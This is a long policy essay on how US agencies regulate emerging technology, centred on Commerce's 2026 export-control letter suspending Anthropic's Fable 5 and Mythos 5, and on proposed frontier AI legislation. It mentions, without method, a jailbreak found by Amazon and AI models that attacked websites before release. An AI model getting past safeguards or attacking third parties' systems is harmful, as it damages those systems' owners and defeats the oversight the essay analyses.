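On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in California, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive. The company sells drafting and case-management tools for lawyers that depend on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. It was still negotiating with the government, and its public comments thanked the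 administration.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable stayed under the licence requirement, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

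On June 30, Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Legion then had nothing left to sue over and dropped its case, as its lawyers discussed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### The government's account and the company's

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, officials learned a couple of weeks before the letter that Anthropic had made Mythos available to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and threatened export controls then. The administration had also told Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of the June order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to the President,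 said that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

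A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the June 9 release and heard no objection. According to Anthropic's side, officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain. Another source denied that the company had ever refused to fix a problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It argued that no developer could currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

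The two sides agree that Amazon found a way around the safeguards, that officials asked Anthropic on Friday to take the model down, and that Fable stayed online until the letter arrived. They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic knew enough to fix it. The public evidence on its seriousness favours the company. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried, some much weaker, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose whom to consult. The government published nothing and may have had intelligence about foreign access that it could not share.

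The settlement is consistent with both accounts. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Officials could credit their pressure for the fix, while Anthropic could argue that it inconvenienced customers and removed little danger. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own experts thought well of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate.

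Some observers suspected that hostility toward Anthropic had instead motivated the export controls. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling did not cover the Commerce letter, and no judge has examined whether the same hostility influenced it.

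### The "is informed" letter

BIS usually controls exports by publishing lists of products, countries and buyers. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for an export that previously needed none. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it sometimes follows them with a public rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

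Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos's hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreign person in the world. A British hospital or a Canadian programmer, for example, has no obvious link to Chinese military intelligence.

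The other is the 2018 act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, which allows "interim controls". The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that accompanies this provision. Kessler testified that BIS had not held an interagency review and did not need one, which answers part of their question.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

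Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. If Anthropic gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its San Francisco office, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to France. Commerce's case was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with model weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model.

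Customers are in a different position because they receive a model's answers but not its weights, source code or design. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to correct a billing program, the model runs on a server in the United States and sends back the corrected text. A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review observed that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown cited three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export. The opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

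Commerce has two possible responses. The first is that foreign developers can question a model millions of times and train their own system on the replies, a process called distillation, so access may gradually give away the technology. Harvard Law Review found this unpersuasive because the rules on deemed exports do not cover object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein offered a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled product, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. But this argument applies only to dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides dispute. The letter also named the models but no particular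 outputs.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology already covered by its rules. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both took it as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. Legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has, but the inference is stronger here because BIS had disclaimed the power in writing.

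A court might still have upheld the directive. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its provisions on judicial review, and the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on its interpretation of the APA. A challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, and judges are cautious about second-guessing the government on national security. Legion's suit would have tested how far that caution goes.

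### Voluntary review and licensing

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release, and the company began with about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited release began.

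The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a statute. Officials decide which models need review, who may use them early and when the public may have them. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. An administration official also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. According to S&P Global, when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that developers now knew the bureau could restrict a model's spread if they did not use the voluntary process. Such a threat can make a voluntary process compulsory in practice, even if officials never carry it out again.

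Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. A company may also accept a short review because it wants government contracts, or protection from blame if criminals misuse the model. But a system can still amount to licensing when some applicants are willing. The better test is what happens to a company that refuses, and in June 2026 the only example was Anthropic.

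Defenders of the directive can reply that the government had to act fast. If Fable had given anyone the hacking abilities of Mythos, attackers could have used them against hospitals and banks within days, while a rule would have taken a year or more. Just Security, which criticised the secrecy of the letter, conceded that private directives to single companies may be Commerce's only option unless the government is willing to regulate AI more broadly. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Few participants deny that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. They disagree about who should decide, by what published standard, and whether a company can appeal.

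The need for speed explains why Lutnick sent a letter on June 12 instead of proposing a rule. It does not explain why Commerce published no reasons in the following 18 days, or why officials reviewed GPT-5.6's customers individually when nobody had reported an emergency with that model. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use its temporary category for products it has not yet classified to publish the technical threshold at which a model needs a licence. Every developer would then know the rule, and BIS could write it without a new statute, but the doubt about remote access would remain.

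### The unpublished framework and the September commitments

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting on August 4, the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the framework. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

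According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours but cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so an advance review would be more useful for an open model. However, the best open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an American government review.

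The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published benchmark for hacking ability would show attackers what the NSA worries about. But it could publish the procedure, the time limits and the way to contest a decision without revealing those concerns. Secrecy also discourages participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they know so little about.

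On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The Biden White House had obtained similar commitments in 2023, when leading developers promised to test their systems before release. Commerce cannot enforce such promises, so enforcement would fall to the FTC under the law on deception.

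### Commerce's actions on the four tests

No court ruled on any of these actions. The reporting duty and the control on weights ended before anyone challenged them, and Legion dropped its suit when Commerce withdrew the directive. The directive therefore set no legal precedent. Commerce could send the same letter to another developer, which would face the same choice between obeying at once and risking prosecution while it argued about the meaning of "release".

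The measures that bound companies did not last. The reporting duty ended after less than fifteen months, and the administration abandoned the control on weights four months after BIS issued it. The voluntary testing agreements continued through a change of President and a change of name, probably because they placed little burden on developers and were useful to both administrations. The executive order and its framework have not yet been through a change of President, and a new President could revoke the order on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's.

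Congress has neither approved nor overridden what Commerce did. The House has passed a bill that would give Commerce the authority that is most in doubt, and members of both parties have questioned the letter. Several broader bills on frontier AI are pending.

The directive was the fastest agency action in these cases. Commerce acted within a day of Amazon's warning, but Fable had already been public for three days. Had the danger been as grave as officials believed, someone might have exploited it in that time. The government had worked with Anthropic for weeks before the release on testing Fable's safeguards, and the voluntary agreements gave it a chance to find the problem before June 9, but it first acted on a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors.

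## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Commerce imposed its restriction on Anthropic's models in a day, and it lasted 18 days, while the FAA's rule for small drones took nine years and is still in force. In the table, a settled rule means a statute, legislative rule or court decision that answered the main question. The FDA's software policies and its laboratory test policy are separate cases because they had such different outcomes. The count for laboratory tests starts with the 1976 device law.

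| Case | When the law is silent | Main tool | Years to a settled rule | Survived in court | Lasted | Won in Congress | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs (Copyright Office) | Allowed | Guidance, then deferral to Congress | 16 (1964–1980) | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI (Copyright Office) | Allowed | Guidance on authorship, advice on training | 6 on authorship (2019–2025); none on training | Authorship upheld; advice not open to challenge | Authorship yes; training doubtful | Only in part, on replicas | Authorship yes; training no |
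| Medical software (FDA) | Forbidden if a device | Guidance and enforcement discretion | 29 (1987–2016), partly still open | Untested | Mostly | Mostly | Mixed |
| Laboratory tests (FDA) | Forbidden on paper, allowed in practice | Enforcement discretion, then a legislative rule | 49 (1976–2025) | Struck down | Non-enforcement yes; rule no | No | No |
| Online privacy (FTC) | Allowed | Consent orders | 4 for children (1995–1999); none for adults after 31 | Authority upheld once; remedies cut | Enforcement yes; wider projects no | Children yes; adults no | Early on notices, late on a rule |
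| AI products (FTC) | Allowed | Consent orders and inquiries | None after 3 | Untested | False-claims cases yes; Rytr no | No action | False claims yes; facial recognition no |
| Drones (FAA) | Forbidden | Case-by-case approval, then a legislative rule | 9 (2007–2016) | Mostly upheld | Yes | Yes, with corrections | No |
| Data processing and broadband (FCC) | Allowed | Legislative rules and orders | 14 for data processing (1966–1980); 23 for broadband (2002–2025) | Data processing mostly upheld; last broadband order struck down | Data processing yes; broadband no | Data processing yes; broadband no | Data processing yes; broadband no |
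| Frontier models (Commerce) | Allowed | Voluntary testing and one licensing letter | None after 3 | Untested | Testing yes; binding measures no | No action | Fast, but after release |

Four factors could plausibly explain the results: what happens to the product while the law is silent, how much power the agency has behind its advice, whether the agency began with small steps, and whether Congress had something specific to pass. Each fits some cases but not others.

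### Who pays for delay

Companies have little reason to help an agency write a rule if they can sell their product while the law is silent, but they lose money every month if they have to wait for the agency's approval. Drone companies sent the FAA thousands of petitions and accepted its conditions, and their trade association pressed for a general rule. Website operators were already free to collect personal information, so they had no such reason to want a privacy law. The people who would have gained from one were scattered, and many did not know what the sites collected.

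Lutnick's letter reversed the default for Anthropic's models overnight, and the company made concessions within 18 days. The letter gave officials far more bargaining power than the voluntary agreements had.

Computer programs and data processing are exceptions to the pattern. Companies could sell both freely when the agencies first acted, yet both ended up with lasting rules that Congress wrote into law. Neither agency was trying to take much away from the industry. Registration gave programmers an added benefit, and the 1980 distinction left computer firms alone. A permissive default mainly hinders an agency that wants to stop firms from doing something they already do.

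Banning a technology by default doesn't make an agency write rules quickly. The ban on commercial drones burdened companies heavily and the FAA very little, so the pressure fell on people who could not write the rule. An agency's practice also matters more than its stated view of the law. The FDA claimed authority over laboratory tests but chose not to enforce it, so laboratories had no reason to seek a rule.

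### Why firms follow guidance

Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups across eight fields of regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), to learn why companies follow agency guidance that does not legally bind them. He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow it, but feel little in some fields. The pressure is strong where a company needs the agency's approval or deals with the same officials year after year. It can also come from employees who want the company to comply, or from fear of an enforcement case, which costs money even if the company wins.

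A company with an application pending at the FDA will usually run the tests that new guidance recommends, because a reviewer who wants those tests can hold up the product for months. A shopping website has no application pending at the FTC, which may never look at it. Parrillo lists FTC consumer protection among the fields where the incentives to follow guidance are weak. The Copyright Office has been in the FDA's position with its guidance on AI authorship, which affects people applying for registration, and in the FTC's position with its report on training, since companies don't apply to the Office before training a model.

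The FTC's privacy settlements are an exception, since companies studied them closely although the agency approves nothing in advance. Parrillo's point about employees may explain this. Large companies hired privacy lawyers whose job included following the settlements. The FAA's 2007 notice is an exception in the other direction. The FAA had full power to approve aircraft, but many commercial drone operators never applied, and it rarely caught them. Parrillo found weak incentives in a similar group, polluters who discharge into water without seeking a permit.

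Scholars disagree about why agencies rely so heavily on guidance. Brito (2014) argues that they often use it to escape White House review and other checks that slow down rulemaking. Parrillo found little sign of officials trying to coerce companies in bad faith, and his finding is more credible because he interviewed companies as well as officials. He traced most of the pressure to the way Congress had designed the programmes. Officials who refused to depart from their guidance were often responding to demands for consistency, some of them from industry. But officials can avoid checks without meaning to coerce anyone, so Brito may also be right. The FDA's decision to skip comments on its January 2026 software guidance fits Brito's account fairly well.

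An agency's power to approve products explains whether companies comply with its policy, but not whether the policy lasts. The FDA could use its full authority over medical devices to enforce its 2022 reading of the decision-support exclusion, but new leaders replaced that reading after just over three years.

### Whether to start small

Several scholars have recommended informal methods for new technology. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended agencies' use of warnings in place of rules or formal cases. He limited the argument to rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still shifting, and thought such warnings much harder to justify in mature ones. Hurwitz and Manne (2020) proposed that agencies treat regulation as a process of discovery, because uncertainty affects nearly everything they do, not only the details Congress leaves out. Thierer (2022), in *Governing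 Emerging Technology*, called flexible "soft law" (guidance, voluntary standards and other non-binding measures) the "second-best option". He thought traditional governance unlikely to work because technology moves fast, society is divided, and regulation is nearly permanent once made.

The 1964 decision on computer programs and the FDA's 2020 authorisation of a single product with a plan for future changes both support this advice. Each committed its agency to very little, and Congress later adopted both ideas.

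Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, replied to Wu with the FDA's record on medical software. He argued that the agency's informal policy of the late 1980s closely matched Wu's recommendation but became outdated during a computer revolution. Agencies tend to leave a weak early policy in place until a tragedy or another large failure forces them to reconsider. He contrasted this with the FCC, which started with informal warnings about the internet and then turned them into binding rules. In his view, an agency should use threats briefly, on the way to firm legal action, and it can experiment with the timing of its rules if it fears acting too soon. For example, a rule could expire after three years unless the agency renews it.

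Cortez's account of the FDA has held up well, and the laboratory tests are an even stronger example of the same problem. His FCC example has held up poorly, because the agency turned its warnings into rules but the rules did not last. Firm legal action needs a statute that supports it, and the FCC's statute did not clearly support the rules.

Thierer's worry about permanence also looks overstated. The FCC's 2015 broadband rules and the FDA's laboratory rule were both short-lived, and one of the longest-lasting policies in the table was an informal choice not to enforce a law.

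An agency can reverse a small step only while few people depend on it. That was true of software registration in the 1960s, but no longer true of the policy on laboratory tests by 2024. Agencies should therefore use Wu's condition about mature industries to decide when to stop relying on threats, but the FDA had no procedure for noticing that it had reached that point. A review date in the original policy would have helped.

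The FCC's 1980 distinction breaks the pattern because it was a large, firm step and it lasted. The children's privacy law was also binding from the start. In both cases the agency had spent years gathering evidence before it bound anyone, which may matter more than the size of the step. By contrast, each drone exemption was tiny, and the FAA learned little from them before it proposed its rule.

Courts may also defer less to informal policies now. Huddleston (2019), in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, thought that soft law had freed some technologies from outdated rules but could be abused, and examined how far judges would defer to it. *Loper Bright* has since settled much of that question.

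### What Congress is willing to pass

In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) attributed agencies' boldness to the weakness of Congress. The two parties had moved so far apart that lawmakers could rarely update statutes, so agencies adapted old ones themselves. The article's main examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's use of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's attempts to modernise electricity markets under the Federal Power Act. Freeman and Spence argued that if a polarised Congress cannot compromise, an agency may have the better claim to democratic legitimacy, especially on problems the original Congress never foresaw.

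Michael Herz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, contrasted the present with 1970, when President Nixon's administration turned an 1899 law against obstructing harbours into a permit system for water pollution. The system never quite took hold, but two years later Congress replaced it with the Clean Water Act. Herz agreed with the article that Congress no longer responds this way.

The nine cases partly support this. Congress has not passed a general privacy law or settled the status of broadband, but it did legislate on computer programs, medical software and hobby drones. In those three cases, lawmakers already had a specific text or a working policy, and they mostly had to confirm it.

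The VALID Act on laboratory tests and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas were both detailed proposals, but neither has become law. VALID would have created a new regulatory system for an industry that had none, and NO FAKES would create a new right that platforms must enforce. The drone registration clause only restored a system that had already existed. Congress seems much more willing to ratify an agency's existing work than to create something new, especially when an organised industry opposes it.

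The courts have also limited agencies more than Freeman and Spence expected Congress to. The Supreme Court upheld the energy commission's rule on paying customers to use less electricity in 2016, but struck down the main climate plan for power stations in *West Virginia v. EPA*. When agencies fill gaps left by Congress, judges now interpret the statutes for themselves.

### Three other agencies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had almost no rules for self-driving cars in 2021. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no standard covered how an automated system should drive. The House had passed a bill on the subject in 2017, but it died in the Senate. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies, under its power to investigate defects, to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and to report the more serious ones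 within one day.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order banned nothing, but the law behind it carried penalties. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first crash reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million. President Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the reporting requirement, but in 2025 NHTSA kept it and loosened it, giving companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of collisions that caused only trivial damage.

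This fits the explanations based on enforcement power and small steps rather well. It also supports Cortez, because five years of reports have not yet led to a general rule. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that NHTSA's head told companies in July 2026 to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. That was a threat of the kind Wu defended, but it came long after driverless taxis had begun carrying paying passengers. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described federal work on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. NHTSA plans to begin by asking the public how to measure a system's performance. The crash reports should at least help it identify what to measure.

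The SEC took the opposite approach to cryptocurrency. Its main statutes require anyone who sells a security to register it or qualify for an exemption, and a 1946 decision defines one kind of security as an investment in a common enterprise whose profits come from other people's efforts. From 2017 the SEC argued that many digital tokens met this definition and sued their sellers one by one. In July 2023 a New York judge held that Ripple's sales of its token to institutions were securities sales but that its sales on public exchanges were not, and weeks later another judge on the same court rejected that distinction. Coinbase, a large exchange, had petitioned the SEC for rules, and in January 2025 an appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write any. The SEC's new leaders dropped its case against Coinbase the next month.

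As the nine cases would lead one to expect, Congress then passed the GENIUS Act of 2025 on stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, but not the broader Clarity Act. The Clarity Act was meant to settle when a digital asset is a security, which also determines how power is divided between the SEC and the commission that oversees futures markets (PYMNTS, *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*, 2026). On September 15, 2026, it won 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The SEC had meanwhile turned to legislative rules, proposing in August two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour under which some tokens would not count as securities (Randall (2026), in *Atkins*). If it adopts them, they will be harder to undo than the lawsuits were.

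The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, provides a test of the explanation about guidance. On November 4, 2026, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the administration's current term for AI. An earlier bulletin on banks' mathematical models covers conventional systems, and the new framework mainly covers generative AI and agents that act on their own. The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to recovery after a failure. The OCC (2026) explained that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can send payments might therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

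The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards but shows banks what examiners may consider, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Parrillo's findings suggest that most banks will follow it, because OCC examiners inspect them regularly and a bank that wants to merge may need the agency's approval. Harker (2026) had argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners could check banks' AI with the tools they already had.

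The OCC wrote almost everything in terms of what a bank "may" or "could" do, and it expects to update the document regularly. If the updates come, this approach answers Cortez's worry about stale policies. The greater risk is that examiners will treat the sixteen components as a checklist, because a list is easier to apply consistently than judgment. It is far too early to apply the four tests, but the OCC began with an inspection system that firms cannot avoid, which the FTC has never had.

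### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. The FDA and FAA can both keep products off the market and refuse an application from a company that ignores their guidance, so it is hard to tell which power matters more. Many of the entries in the table also depend on judgment. For example, counting the drone case from the 1981 circular on model aircraft gives 35 years instead of nine. The three additional agencies help a little, but they were not a random sample either.

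People know about these cases because somebody fought over them. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance fills 20 to 200 times as many pages as its regulations, and only a tiny and unrepresentative part of it reaches a court. Much of the rest probably settles small questions about new products without anyone objecting, so the table may make agencies look less successful than they are. It may also leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as a harmful product that no agency examined.

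The comparison also covers only one country. In a parliamentary system, a government with a majority can usually pass the missing statute itself, so an agency has less need to improvise. American agencies also face courts that can strike down a rule nationwide and a Senate where most bills need 60 votes.

Most of the lasting successes are also old. The rules on computer programs, data processing and children's privacy all date from before 2000. In these cases, no court has yet reviewed a legislative rule that an agency proposed after *Loper Bright*. The FAA's rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight could be the first to be reviewed.

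## Proposals for frontier AI, judged against the cases

Most of the agencies in the nine cases had to apply statutes that Congress wrote before the technology existed. For frontier models, members of Congress are trying to write a new statute, and each of their proposals copies something an agency has already tried.

Frontier models are harder to regulate than drones or pacemakers. Developers release new ones several times a year, while even the FTC's children's privacy rule, which was written quickly, took a year. The developer also holds most of the evidence. In 1998 FTC staff could study websites by visiting them, but outsiders cannot see how a company trained a model or what went wrong in its tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.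 Harm can also come before any enforcement case, and even before release. The models that hacked websites in 2026 were not yet on sale, so a review at the point of sale would have missed them.

### Relying on existing law

One position is that the government has enough power for now. On the day President Trump signed the June 2026 order on voluntary testing, the White House science office posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and warned that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026) quotes the post and adds that the President may lack the power to compel developers without new legislation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also wants to try existing law first. States can use general law too, as Florida did on June 1 when it sued OpenAI for public nuisance.

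This approach resembles the FTC's privacy enforcement. Agencies can use it immediately, and they avoid a defeat like the FDA's over laboratory tests because they claim little new power. But it would probably share the weaknesses of the FTC's enforcement, since a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less and a case about a model's harm may take years.

The administration has not kept to its position either. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the June order, and officials have since reviewed other models under an unpublished framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls this de facto licensing and asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The White House's SI (super intelligence) Force has now told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December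 31. Wu would probably defend such demands in a fast-moving industry, but Cortez's reply also applies, since later officials can drop demands that have no statute behind them.

### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California bill on frontier models in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt a second bill, SB 53, around the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Since January 2026 the law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish whistleblowers.

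New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

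These laws repair a weakness in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which punishes deception but does not make a company promise anything. California requires large developers to say what they will do and can then hold them to it. Companies may write undemanding frameworks, much as websites in the 1990s posted privacy notices that did little to limit what they collected. Much will depend on how thoroughly the states check. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Illinois's audits are the best answer to weak frameworks, but they are more than a year away.

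### The June draft and the fight over state law

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have licensed the auditors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and gained the power to write rules. The sponsors proposed to give it $100 million a year, up from the current $15 million, and to let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

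In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, for example by banning deepfakes. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that a developer may build discrimination into a model during training, so a state that can regulate only the model's use will act too late. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it would override state laws.

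In 1965 Congress replaced the FTC's cigarette rule with a milder warning and barred any other, and critics could cite that precedent against the June draft. The comparison is a little unfair, because the June draft let an agency strengthen the requirements later and the 1965 law did not. Preemption was also a political risk, since it had helped defeat the general privacy bills of 2022 and 2024.

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of it as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill placed greater duties on larger developers and still aimed for uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee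 this Summer*, 2026).

Companies wrote proposals too. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, arguing that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". A bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If Hashim is right, the leaked bill is closer to the 1965 cigarette law than the June draft was.

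### Three bills in December

By December 4, three proposals would each have the Commerce Department house a new regulator to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

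| Proposal | Who checks the model or developer | What the government could do | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Licensed private auditors | Write rules and oversee audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, without which a developer may not release a model | Stronger laws stand |
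| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities | Stronger laws stand |

The SAFE AI draft is the most demanding. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would address the incidents of 2026. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the people whose websites the models attacked, since the FTC would struggle to help them under Section 5. CAISI could also make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep humans in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

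The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. By then developers will probably have replaced every model now on sale. Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten it by starting with the simplest duties, such as incident reports, which large developers already file in California.

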